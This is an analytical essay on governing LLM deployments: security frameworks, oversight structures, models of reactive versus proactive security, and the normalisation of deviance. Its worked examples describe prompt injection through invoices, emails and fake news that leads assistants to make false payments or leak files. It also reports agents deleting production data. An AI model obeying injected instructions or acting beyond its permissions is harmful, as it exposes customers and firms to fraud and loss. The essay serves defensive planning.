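The broadest framework is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which covers many risks besides security. The current version, 1.0, dates from January 2023. As arc42's *NIST AI RMF* notes, it describes a process for managing risk, not a fixed set of controls. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that follow it keep an inventory of their AI systems, document who is responsible for what, evaluate security, decide explicitly whether a system should go ahead, and plan for incidents and later changes. NIST added a companion document on generative AI in July 2024. It is now revising the framework, and NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) page mentions a White House instruction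 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Removing them would not affect any of the practices described here.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a draft by Megas and colleagues, is closer to the subject. It considers how AI changes each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework and gives each a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 3. For securing AI systems, finding and recording vulnerabilities gets a 1 and the software inventory a 2. Clear roles and responsibilities, which include making a human responsible for an AI system's actions, get a 3, though Megas and colleagues stress that this means "foundational", not unimportant. The ranking counts against the view that missing ownership is the main cause of late discovery, since anyone who held that view would surely have given roles and responsibilities a 1. It is not strong evidence, however, because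 Megas and colleagues call the priorities subjective, based on expertise and observation in the field.

The profile is not finished. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, NIST is still reviewing comments on the December 2025 draft, after more working sessions in April and May 2026. The subject is the same, but the name changed because a presidential order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. The profile is voluntary, but the consultancy KPMG thinks regulators may come to use it as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care, which could make ignoring it costly.

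Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, but not against NIST's documents. The company has to assign roles, assess AI risks at planned intervals and before significant changes, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists more specific controls, such as keeping event logs, any of which a company may leave out if it gives a reason. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a company has a process for managing AI risks, but it does little to show that anyone has tested whether a false invoice could trick the company's claims assistant.

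The UK government's January 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI is the most specific about security. It led to a European standard, EN 304 223, set out in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the UK code and on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies. National standards bodies had to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards by 30 September 2026, but this obligation does not apply to companies. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation as its basis.

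ETSI uses "shall" for what a company must do to meet the standard and "should" for what it merely recommends. The difference is revealing.

| Practice | Status in the ETSI standard |
|---|---|
| Inventory of assets and the connections between them | Required |
| A named person as risk owner | Not mentioned |
| Threat modelling, including after a change of settings | Required |
| Only the permissions that the system needs | Required |
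| Testing before deployment | Required |
| Independent testers | Recommended |
| Logs of what the system and its users do | Required |
| Analysing those logs | Recommended |
| A fixed deadline for repairs | Not mentioned |
| An incident plan that the company has tested | Required |
| New security tests after a major update | Recommended, for developers |

A company can therefore meet the standard while keeping logs that nobody analyses. ETSI divides duties between types of organisation, such as developers and system operators, and lets each organisation choose who carries them out. The insurer counts as both because it built the application and runs it. The insurer may also weigh the cost of a control against its own tolerance for risk, so two insurers could both follow the standard and end up with very different protection.

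None of these frameworks sets a deadline for repairs. Batzolis and colleagues compare NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 with the EU's AI Act, which is law, and find another gap. Most of the evidence the three call for, such as logs and reports, comes from the stages near deployment. The decisions with the largest consequences, such as what data to train on, come earlier and are usually up to the model company.

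### Who gets the authority

A company also has to decide who has the power to stop a launch or order a repair. Each of the three common arrangements can bring back one of the problems it is meant to solve.

A central committee brings together people from legal, security, privacy, purchasing and the business. It applies the same rules to everyone and can settle conflicts between departments. But it is slow, and its members have other jobs. In a survey described by eWeek, three-quarters of organisations had deployed at least four AI systems in six months. If each of four systems changes once a month, a committee that meets monthly has six meetings to consider 4 launches and 24 changes. It will probably approve launches and ignore changes. It also tends to judge systems from documents the applicants wrote. When ten people share responsibility for a decision, it can be hard to find one who feels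 responsible for fixing any problems that follow.

In a security-led model, the security team approves and tests systems, then monitors them. Its members have the right skills and are at work when a supplier publishes a warning. However, they cannot easily judge what a faster claims process is worth. They may reject so many systems that senior managers begin to overrule them, and other departments may stop seeing security as their responsibility. The developers who have to make the repairs usually report to a different manager, so the security team can end up with a long list of faults and no way to get them fixed.

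The third option is for each business unit to own its systems while a central team writes the standards. The head of claims knows what the assistant does and has the budget to repair it. But the head of claims also gets credit for launching it, so the conflict of interest from the third premise returns. Units may interpret the standards differently, and if they assess themselves, the assessment can become a formality completed just before launch.

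For a large company, a mixture is probably best. The business unit owns the risk and pays for repairs, the security team can block a release or switch a system off, and a committee handles only disputes and requests for exceptions. This also fails if the security team can block releases only in theory. One way to check is to ask when it last did so. If nobody can remember, either no project has needed blocking or the team is afraid to block one. A firm of thirty people does not need this structure, but it still needs one person who can turn the assistant off and who reads the supplier's emails.

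### The insurer at three levels of maturity

Governance maturity is how far an organisation carries out, measures and corrects its checks, rather than only writing them down. Suppose the insurer launches its assistant on 1 March. On 10 May a supplier announces a flaw in one of the assistant's code libraries, along with a fix. On 1 July the developers connect the claims department's mailbox so the assistant can read emails as well as uploaded documents. In mid-September criminals exploit whatever weaknesses remain.

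At low maturity, the insurer has only a policy that tells staff to use AI securely. At middle maturity, it has an inventory, a named owner and a 30-day repair deadline that nobody monitors, and it does a security review and a red-team test before launch. At high maturity, it also does threat modelling, repeats the checks after every change, tracks its deadlines, reads its logs and rehearses incidents. The table shows when the insurer would learn of five weaknesses at each level, and from whom.

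| Weakness | Low maturity | Middle maturity | High maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can change customers' bank details | September, from customers whose payments never arrived | February, from the security reviewer | January, from its own staff during threat modelling |
| It obeys instructions hidden in an uploaded invoice | September, from fraud investigators | February, from the red team | February, from the red team |
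| The library has a flaw, announced on 10 May | September, from investigators | 20 July, from an administrator doing routine updates | 11 May, from the analyst who checks notices against the inventory |
| Emails from the new mailbox bypass the checks on uploads | September, from fraud investigators | September, from fraud investigators | June, from the tester who reviews the change |
| Another library has a flaw that nobody has reported | After an attack, perhaps much later | After an attack, perhaps much later | After an attack, but soon, from the analyst who reads the logs |

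The middle insurer does well until launch. Its red team discovers that the assistant obeys hidden instructions, and since no supplier can fully fix this, the developers add a filter that screens uploaded documents. In July another developer connects the mailbox. The filter does not cover emails, and nobody asks for a second review because the assistant has already passed one. The high-maturity insurer repeats its tests before connecting the mailbox. It also limits payments to the bank account that the customer gave when taking out the policy. A malicious email of a kind the tests missed could still lead to a wrong recommendation or a small false payment to a dishonest customer, but it could not divert another customer's payment to a different account.

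The library flaw shows how much an insurer could gain from better governance. The exposure window opens on 1 March, when the assistant goes into service, and nobody at any of the three insurers could have read about the flaw in the 70 days before the supplier announced it. If the high-maturity insurer installs the fix on 17 May, its window lasts 77 days. The middle insurer's window lasts 141 days if it installs the fix on 20 July, and the low-maturity insurer's lasts about 198 days, until the attack on 15 September. Good governance reduces the exposure after the announcement from 128 days to 7, but does not shorten the 70 days before it.

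In August, the middle- and high-maturity insurers are hard to tell apart on paper. Both have an inventory, an owner and a red-team report, but one has an open route from any stranger's email to its payment system. The example also assumes that people follow the process. Evidence from outside the example is needed to show whether real companies with more mature governance suffer fewer breaches.

### Slow reviews and shadow AI

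The most common practical objection to the governance view is that governance increases shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge. A claims handler who has to wait ten weeks for an approved assistant can photograph a claim today and give it to a chatbot on her own phone. The insurer then has no log, no control over permissions and no contract with the supplier, and it doesn't know this is happening. If reviews drive people to do this, governance creates the unlisted systems described as a risk in the first premise.

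This objection is serious. Suppose a strict review finds 80% of the weaknesses in the tools it covers, but staff secretly bring in 40% of tools without review. It then finds 48% of all weaknesses (0.6 × 0.8). A lighter, faster review that finds only 60% of weaknesses, but that staff avoid for only 10% of tools, finds 54% (0.9 × 0.6). The strict review finds more than that only if staff avoid it for less than about a third of tools. This assumes that hidden tools have as many weaknesses as the others. The strict review does better than these figures suggest if staff mostly hide harmless uses, such as rewording an email, and worse if they hide uses they expect a reviewer to refuse.

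Shadow AI is also common where there are no reviews to avoid, because people adopt whatever is useful and never think to ask. Defenders of governance can say this in reply, but the point about delay still stands. A better reply is that the length of a review can depend on what could go wrong. A tool that rewords text and never receives customer data can get same-day approval from a standard list, while an assistant that pays out money waits for the red team. Providing a good approved chatbot also helps, since a handler who has one at work has less reason to use her phone.

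The company can also look for unapproved tools. Megas and colleagues suggest that organisations track the network traffic of AI tools separately from traffic that people or other programs generate, and a finance department can search expense claims for AI subscriptions. Neither method will detect AI use on a personal phone connected to a mobile network. If the company bans every tool its staff admit to using, they will stop admitting it, so for most tools, registering them first and reviewing them afterwards makes more sense.

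Slow reviews probably cause some shadow AI, but how much is unclear and may vary a lot between companies. A company can investigate its own case fairly easily by recording how long each review takes and asking the users of every unapproved tool it finds whether they knew about the review and why they avoided it. Making the review less strict would achieve little if most of them had never heard of it. If most had applied and given up waiting, the company should hire another reviewer or stop reviewing harmless cases.

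## The view that waiting for attacks can be rational

An organisation that learns of a weakness from an attack may have spent its money sensibly, although on the governance view it has usually neglected something. Reviews, tests and controls are expensive, and many guard against attacks that never happen. An attack shows which of many possible weaknesses criminals actually use. A defender might therefore protect some things in advance and keep some money to spend where attacks occur.

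### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010) summarise the iterated weakest link model, which they introduced in a longer paper the year before. A defender owns an asset that earns an income every round, and there are n ways to attack it, each with a different cost to the attacker. The attacker knows these costs and always uses the cheapest attack that the defender has not blocked, but does not attack if even that one would cost more than it brings in.

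The defender can block any attack by paying for the matching defence in every round, but has only rough estimates of what each attack costs the attacker and so may block the wrong ones. After an attack, the defender can add the defence that would have stopped it, and the attacker moves on to the next cheapest attack.

Payment cards followed this pattern. When British banks replaced signatures with a chip and a PIN, fraud in shops fell as they had expected, but criminals moved elsewhere faster than they had foreseen. Thieves used cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that did not check the chip, and fraud on purchases made without the card present rose far above the banks' forecasts. Many banks then gave customers devices that check the PIN for online payments.

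Böhme and Moore's worked example has an asset worth 1,000, in thousands of dollars. It earns 5% a round, or 50, and a successful attack takes 2.5% of it, or 25. There are 25 possible attacks. The cheapest costs the attacker 15, the next 16, and so on. Each defence costs 1 a round, plus 0.1 for every pair of defences, because defences can get in each other's way. Three formulas describe the defender's position:

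Cost of k defences = k + 0.1 × k(k − 1) ÷ 2

Income left = 50 − cost of defences − 25 if there is an attack

Return on security investment = (losses avoided − cost of defences) ÷ cost of defences

Suppose first that the defender knows every attack's true cost. Eleven attacks cost 25 or less, and the twelfth costs 26, more than the attacker would gain. Eleven defences therefore stop all attacks. They cost 11 + 0.1 × 55 = 16.5 and leave the defender with 33.5. With no defences, the attacker strikes every round and the defender keeps 25. The return on security spending is (25 − 16.5) ÷ 16.5, or 51.5%.

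Ten defences would be worse than none. They would cost 14.5, the attacker would still use the eleventh attack, and the defender would keep only 10.5. The model is named after the weakest link because a nearly complete defence costs almost as much as a complete one and may prevent nothing.

### How uncertainty changes the best plan

The model measures uncertainty by σ, the standard deviation of the defender's errors in estimating attack costs. If σ is 1, most estimates are within 1 of the true cost.

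When σ is 1, a defender who must choose defences once and never adjust them buys a little extra protection. With 11 defences, there is about an 18% chance that one of the remaining attacks is cheap enough to use, and the expected loss is 4.5 a round. A twelfth defence is worth buying because it costs 2.1 and reduces the expected loss to 0.6.

When σ is 4, the same defender's best choice is to buy no defences and lose 25 every round. Fourteen defences would cost 23.1 but save only 16 on average, because they would still leave a 36% chance that the attacker has a profitable way in. Fifteen would cost more than the 25 lost in an attack.

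The answer is different if the defender can add defences later. The table compares the two situations. Böhme and Moore report the numbers of defences and the attack rates, and the income figures follow from the returns they give.

| σ | Defences if the defender must choose once | Income left per round | Advance defences if the defender can add more | Rounds with an attack | Income left per round |
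|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 33.5 | 11 | 0% | 33.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 30.8 | 9 | 6.1% | 33.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 25.0 | 7 | 15.7% | 30.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 25.0 | 3 | 32.7% | 27.7 |

The adaptable defender always buys some defences before any attack. Even when σ is 8, buying three in advance is worthwhile, because the attacks at the top of the list are likely to be cheap and each successful one costs the defender 25. Over the game's 25 rounds, the attack rates correspond to about 1.5, 3.9 and 8.2 attacks. If the defender adds one defence after each attack, the final total is about 11 at every level of uncertainty, and the attacks help the defender choose the right ones.

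When σ is 1, the adaptable defender suffers more attacks than the defender who bought 12 defences at the start (6.1% of rounds against 2.4%) but keeps more money. Böhme and Moore conclude that some of the breaches in the news may be side effects of a sensible strategy rather than engineering failures. They add that the model includes only the defender's own losses, so a strategy that suits a firm may still be bad for the customers whose data it loses.

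Waiting is less attractive when every change to the defences carries a one-off charge, such as for installation and retraining, because reacting becomes more expensive. Böhme and Moore find that a moderately uncertain defender who faces these sunk costs should buy more protection in advance.

### Testing can supply the same information

The case for waiting depends on the alternative. Böhme and Moore compare waiting with guessing, but a defender can also pay someone to find the cheap attacks before a criminal does. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) adds this option to the same model. The defender can buy design reviews at 3 each and tests at 1 each before the system goes into service.

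When initial uncertainty is very high (σ = 16) and there are no reviews or tests, the best number of advance defences is zero and the defender keeps 25.1 a round. With one review and one test, the defender buys five defences and keeps 34.5, more than the 33.5 available to a defender who knows everything about an untested system. Eight reviews and 24 tests raise the figure to 44.6 with only three defences. With 25 reviews and 25 tests, it falls to 42.6 because the later ones find too little to justify their cost.

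Much of this gain comes from the assumption that reviews and tests not only reduce uncertainty in the model but also remove easy attacks, which makes the remaining ones more expensive. After eight reviews and 24 tests, successive attacks differ in cost by 3.6 instead of 1, so only three cost less than 25. Heitzenrater and colleagues chose the formula for this effect because it had a plausible shape. They also assume that developers correctly fix every fault they find, which is generous for any software and especially for prompt injection, which has no complete fix.

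The direction of the result is more believable than its size. A test that costs 1 and reveals the same weakness as an attack that costs 25 is worth buying even if it often finds nothing. This gives a deployer more reason to test its own settings and permissions, which it can inspect and change, than to test a rented model whose faults only the model company can repair.

### A defender who learns from each attack

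Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, consider a defender who, unlike Böhme and Moore's, starts without a list of possible attacks. They prove that, in the long run, this defender can do nearly as well as one who knew the whole system from the beginning and chose the best fixed defence.

They represent a system as a map of steps that an attacker can take, such as breaking into a web server and then moving from it to a database. Each place on the map has a reward for the attacker. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps. The attacker's cost for a step is the money spent on defending it divided by its attack surface, which is how much there is to attack, so steps with a larger attack surface are harder to defend.

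The measure of success is return on attack, the attacker's total reward divided by total cost. A thief who spends $2,000 to steal access keys worth $10,000 has a return of 5. If better defences raise the cost to $8,000, the return falls to 1.25, and the thief may prefer another target. The defender aims to make attacks unprofitable, even if some still succeed.

In one example, a web server sits in front of a more valuable database. If the defender spends the whole budget on the database, attackers can steal from the web server at no cost, so their return is unlimited. If the whole budget goes to the web server, the attackers' return is 5. Splitting the budget evenly reduces it to 1.

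The learning defender starts with no information and allocates nothing, because nobody has attacked yet. After each attack, the defender learns which steps the attacker used and the size of each step's attack surface. The defender keeps a count for every step seen so far and gives each a share of the budget that grows multiplicatively with its count, with a larger increase for steps that are easier to defend. Because the budget is fixed, the other steps' shares shrink. Each new attack changes the shares less as the record of attacks grows.

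Barth and colleagues put a limit on how much this defender can lose by not knowing the system. Let B be the budget, E the number of steps, T the number of attacks, and c the average of 1 divided by each step's attack surface. Compared with the best fixed defence, the attacker's average extra profit per attack is at most:

B × √(ln E ÷ 2T) + B × (ln E + c) ÷ T

Both terms approach zero as T grows. The guarantee holds for any sequence of attacks, even from an attacker who knows exactly how the defender has divided the budget. A similar result holds for return on attack. After enough attacks, the attacker's return against the learner is at most 1 + ε times the return against the best fixed defence, where ε is any small positive margin the defender chooses.

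The number of attacks needed can be large. For a system with ten steps, each with an attack surface of 1, the formula allows extra profit of up to 67% of the budget per attack after ten attacks, 14% after a hundred and 3.7% after a thousand. The guarantee about return on attack requires even more attacks. If three of the ten steps are open to an outsider at the start, Barth and colleagues' condition requires about 7,000 attacks before the attacker's return is certain to be at most twice the ideal, and about 212,000 before it is certain to be within 10% of the ideal. These are worst-case figures, and the defender would probably learn faster against ordinary criminals. Still, the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a firm that faces three serious intrusions in ten years, although it guarantees a great deal for a bank that faces thousands of card frauds.

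The learner can also beat a fixed defence. Suppose there are 20 similar places an attacker could go and only one contains anything worth stealing, but the defender doesn't know which. A fixed defence chosen without that knowledge spreads the budget evenly, which gives the attacker 20 times the return they would get if the whole budget were spent on the right place. The learner finds the right place by seeing where the attackers go. However, Barth and colleagues construct a case in which the best fixed defence slightly outperforms every reactive one.

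The comparison leaves out a defender who both tests in advance and adapts, which is the approach most advocates of proactive security recommend. Barth and colleagues say the result still holds if the proactive defender can reallocate its budget a fixed number of times, but a real security team has more freedom than that. Their theorem shows that a reactive strategy can be respectable, but not that a firm with a red team should dismiss that team.

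### Whether LLM deployments meet the conditions

To reach their result, Barth and colleagues assume that the defender observes attacks, no single attack is ruinous, and money can move freely between defences. Böhme and Moore make much the same assumptions in their model. Both papers predate today's LLMs, so applying their assumptions to LLM deployments is an extrapolation.

Whether waiting is rational depends heavily on what the system can do. An assistant that answers customers' questions from public product manuals meets the conditions fairly well. An attacker might make it say something embarrassing, but customers would notice and the firm could switch it off. An agent that can read a company's email, run commands on its servers and send payments meets them much less well.

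An attack on such an agent can happen without disrupting anything, as with EchoLeak and the Langflow thefts. A defender who doesn't notice the attack cannot add the missing defence, so the attacker can use the same route again.

In Böhme and Moore's example, whether waiting is the better plan can depend on how quickly the defender notices attacks. When σ is 1, a defender who buys nine defences and waits keeps 33.1 a round, while one who buys 12 and never adjusts keeps 30.8. If the attacker can repeat each attack until the defender notices, the waiting defender keeps about 31.7 when noticing takes two rounds, which is still more than 30.8, but only about 28.9 when it takes four.

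Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn (2025) conclude in *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* that a firm with poor monitoring should spend less on prevention than one with good monitoring. Their defender divides a budget between making computers harder to break into and cleaning up compromised ones, guided by an imperfect alarm. A good alarm directs the clean-up money to the right machines, so the defender needs less of it and should spend more on prevention. With a poor alarm, the defender needs a larger reserve to clean up machines that may or may not be infected.

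The two results are compatible when we consider what the reaction requires. In the model by Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues, the clean-up works without an alarm, though less efficiently. A firm can do something similar by replacing its access keys every week and rebuilding its servers from clean copies, whether or not anyone suspects a theft. This would limit how long a Langflow thief could use stolen keys. But it would not bring back a confidential file that an assistant had already sent out, so spending on clean-up cannot replace prevention for that kind of harm.

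Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reactive security is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no next round in which to use what it has learned. Agents with wide permissions can cause nearly catastrophic damage even without an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a coding agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Both were accidents, but an attacker who controlled an agent with the same permissions could do the same damage on purpose, and probably nobody would intervene within 103 seconds.

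Even a loss well short of ruinous can change how many defences are worth buying in advance. In Böhme and Moore's example, an attack costs the defender 25, exactly what the attacker gains. But an attacker who deletes a firm's files may gain very little while costing the firm a great deal. If the attacker's gain stays at 25 and σ is 1, a defender who buys 12 defences in advance instead of nine spends about 82 more over the whole game and avoids about 1.5 attacks. The extra defences therefore pay for themselves once an attack costs the defender more than about 55, a little over twice the original figure.

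A recent model of LLM security looks more favourable to reaction, but it relies on a related assumption. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, describe a race in which the attacker and the defender both search for a weakness. The defender chooses how much to spend on finding weaknesses first and on repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker sees these choices and decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up entirely when:

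discovery rate × repair rate ≥ attacker's gain × search speed ÷ cost of searching

Here the gain is per unit of time, and the search speed and cost are per unit of effort. Suppose the right-hand side is 100 and the defender's discovery and repair rates are each 5 a month. The attacker then wins half the races, and the expected time under an attacker's control is 0.1 months per weakness. Doubling the discovery rate cuts the attacker's chance of winning to 29% and the expected time to 0.059 months. Doubling the repair rate also cuts the chance to 29%, but it cuts the expected time to 0.029 months. Faster repair has the larger effect because it makes winning less valuable to the attacker and also ends each break-in sooner.

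In Majumdar and Chavan's model, harm grows steadily with time. That fits a criminal who rents out a hijacked server by the hour well, but it fits one who copies a customer database in the first minute poorly. Majumdar and Chavan note that learning from incidents can prevent a repetition but not the original harm.

A further problem is that one cheap attack can reach many victims. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines LLM agents that trade shares on the basis of news. An attacker writes a false story for less than a cent, and every agent that reads the same feed may act on it, with about $16,000 of forced trades per agent. Each extra victim costs the attacker nothing. Finding a story that works may take more effort than posting it, but the attacker can spread that effort over all the victims.

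In Majumdar and Chavan's model, if searching becomes ten times cheaper, the product of the defender's two rates must become ten times larger to deter the attacker. They find that when deterrence is too expensive, a defender may reasonably stop short of it and accept continued attacks. In Böhme and Moore's example, if all 25 attacks cost the attacker almost nothing, the defender has to block every one, which costs 55 a round, more than the asset earns.

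**Moving the budget.** Barth and colleagues imagine a security chief who can easily reassign staff from firewalls to databases. Some changes to an LLM deployment are that easy. Removing a permission may take an afternoon, and the head of claims at the imaginary insurer could lower the assistant's payment limit the same day.

Other defences are harder to add after an attack. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 proposed defences against prompt injection. Eight require a new prompt structure, four require a different underlying model, and 33 need extra computing. A firm that has built its procedures around one model would find changing models slow and expensive. A deployer also cannot pay to repair a rented model itself, so it must ask the model company to do so or leave. In Böhme and Moore's model, sunk costs like these favour buying more protection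 at the start.

For an agent with wide permissions, the assumption that no attack is ruinous holds only if something outside the model limits what the agent can do. The assumption that staff will notice attacks holds only if the firm logs the agent's actions and somebody reads the logs. The assumption about budgets holds for permissions and settings but not for the model itself.

The firm can repair the first failure by reducing the permissions. Böhme and Moore's example doesn't include this kind of defence. Each defence in it blocks one attack and leaves the others as profitable as before. A payment limit reduces the gain from every attack, including those nobody has thought of. If it cut the attacker's gain from 25 to 17, only three attacks would be worth carrying out. A defender who knew which they were could block them for 3.3 and keep 46.7 a round, compared with 33.5 without the limit.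 The limit would be worth having as long as it cost the business less than 13.2 a round in lost usefulness. Once the possible loss is contained, waiting to see which of the remaining attacks occur is much more reasonable.

### Planned learning and chasing the last attack

Barth and colleagues distinguish their strategy from "myopic bug-chasing", which they think probably does not work. A firm might, for example, have recorded ten attacks on its LLM systems: six through exposed servers, three through stolen keys and one through a malicious document. If all three routes are equally hard to defend, Barth and colleagues' strategy allocates about 67% of the budget to servers, 22% to keys and 11% to documents.

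When the eleventh attack comes through a document, the method raises the share of defensive effort devoted to documents to about 15% and leaves 63% on servers. A security team that responds only to the latest attack would move everyone onto documents, perhaps because the chief executive has just read about the incident, and would leave the servers open to the firm's most common type of attack. An attacker who noticed this habit could stage a small attack in one place before a large one in another.

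Barth and colleagues advise security chiefs to invest in monitoring, prepare to test and install fixes quickly, and consider all past attacks but give older ones progressively less weight. Giving older attacks less weight suits LLM deployments, because a firm may learn little about its present system from an attack that happened before it changed the model and removed half the agent's permissions.

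Spending more on security in total after an attack can be right, because attacks often come in bursts. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) uses a model in which each attack temporarily makes another more likely. In its simulations, a budget that responds to these bursts consistently does better than a fixed one. It is still a mistake to give the latest attack too much weight when deciding where to spend the money. A firm might therefore bring in extra staff for a month after an incident but divide their time according to the whole record.

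Learning also depends on how broadly the defender repairs. After a malicious invoice has fooled the claims assistant, the insurer can block that exact wording or stop invoices from triggering payments at all. Majumdar and Chavan calculate the difference, assuming that each test picks one attack at random and every repair works. With 1,000 possible attacks in ten equal families, removing them all takes an expected 7,485 tests if each repair fixes only the attack found, but about 29 if it fixes the whole family.

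Until the first attack, a firm that has planned to wait can look the same as one that has not considered the matter, because neither has bought the missing defence. A firm that is waiting on purpose, however, can name the risks it has left open, the most each could cost, how it would notice an attack, and how it would fund a repair. Some firms of this kind may be among the roughly one-third of organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey that did no security assessment of AI tools. But many firms have no list of their AI systems, and a firm cannot have decided to leave a system unprotected if it does not know that the system exists. The models also do not show that waiting is worthwhile in practice, and evidence from hospitals suggests that it often is not.

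## The view that uneventful use teaches organisations to accept risk

An organisation can judge a risk sensibly when it launches a system and still be badly exposed two years later. One explanation, from the sociology of disasters, is that people who use a system every day without trouble come to feel it is safe. They relax one control, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. When an attacker arrives, nobody is looking for the weakness, even if somebody knew about it at the start.

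### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had got past the O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of its booster rockets. In the hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

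According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find managers who had broken the rules, but she found in the archives that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* concludes that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct.

The mistake developed over years. Engineers first saw hot gas damage an O-ring on the second shuttle flight. In *System Effects*, Vaughan gives three reasons why such damage stopped worrying them. Sometimes the next flight had little or no damage, so they believed they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage happened in circumstances so unusual that they didn't expect a repeat. Eventually it happened so often that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Each safe return made them more confident,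 and each decision to fly became a precedent for the next. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger tragedy*, NASA waived its own requirements for the O-rings rather than stop flying to redesign the joint. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which insiders gradually come to treat as normal something that would alarm an outsider.

NASA grounded the shuttle for plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the schedule left no time to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Before every flight, a four-level review open to all specialists examined the engineering risks, but the reviewers depended on the project engineers' own analysis and ended up endorsing it. This makes it hard to blame a lack of governance.

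### From O-rings to AI assistants

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to LLMs in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. In the passages quoted by Willison (2025), Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of LLMs as reliable even though models do not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker can influence their input. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security", let models take more consequential actions and drop the human checks.

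Willison has the same worry, and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes economic harm that makes headlines. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, he admits that he gives coding agents almost complete control of his computer and thinks "oh, it's fine" each time nothing goes wrong. He predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. This habit is older than LLMs. Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, described it at ordinary software companies, using anecdotes from his own career.

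The caterer's email about penguins is a small example of how an organisation might start to accept risk. An employee who asks about lunch and gets a fact about penguins has watched a prompt injection succeed, but it is harmless and the natural response is to laugh. If something similar happens every few weeks, staff may come to think of it as a quirk of the assistant, although an attacker could use the same route to instruct the assistant to send out a confidential file.

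Relaxing controls in small steps can also hide how much the risk has grown. The imaginary insurer's claims assistant pays claims under £500 by itself. After a few uneventful months, a manager doubles the limit to £1,000. A later manager raises it to £2,000, and a third to £4,000. Suppose criminals have a 1% chance each month of finding a way to trigger false payments, and would get 100 through at the full limit before anyone noticed. The expected loss is 1% × 100 × £500 = £500 a month at first, and £4,000 a month after the third change. Nobody approved that eightfold increase as a whole, because each manager only doubled a limit that had caused no trouble.

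LLM deployments differ from the shuttle in two ways that make a clean record less reassuring. NASA's engineers could examine the O-rings after each flight, whereas a successful prompt injection may go unnoticed. No one was trying to make the O-rings fail, whereas computer systems face intelligent adversaries who adapt, as *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) points out. Criminals who ignored an assistant that could pay out £500 may take an interest once it can pay out £4,000.

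### What a quiet year is worth

If a weakness has a 1% chance of leading to a noticed incident each month, and the months are independent, the chance of a year without such an incident is 0.99¹², or about 89%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Chance of a noticed incident each month | Chance of a quiet year | Chance of three quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
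| 1% | 88.6% | 69.6% |
| 5% | 54.0% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 6.9% | 0.03% |

A quiet year is therefore good evidence against a weakness that would cause an incident every few months, but it does little to distinguish a safe system from a moderately dangerous one. Suppose a manager initially thinks the monthly chance of an incident is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. After a quiet year, the manager should still give the higher rate a 47% chance. To reject the 1% rate with the usual 95% confidence, the firm would need 299 quiet months, or almost 25 years. The space shuttle's record was similarly weak evidence of safety. It had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch, but a run that long would occur 38% of the time even if one flight in 25 were fatal.

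The calculation covers only incidents that somebody notices. If attackers succeed in 5% of months and the firm notices one success in five, it has the same 89% chance of a quiet year, but about 39% of those quiet years contain at least one successful attack.

Evidence from many firms is much stronger. A hundred firms with similar systems accumulate 1,200 months of experience in a year. If each had an independent 1% risk every month, the chance that all of them had a quiet year would be less than one in 100,000. A deployer could reasonably find such a record reassuring if the other firms were good at noticing attacks and willing to report them.

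### How people judge a lucky escape

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) ran experiments on near misses, events in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In the first, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

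In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, but did not necessarily think failure was less likely. A company could therefore have an accurate estimate of the probability of failure in its list of risks while its staff behaved as if the probability were much lower.

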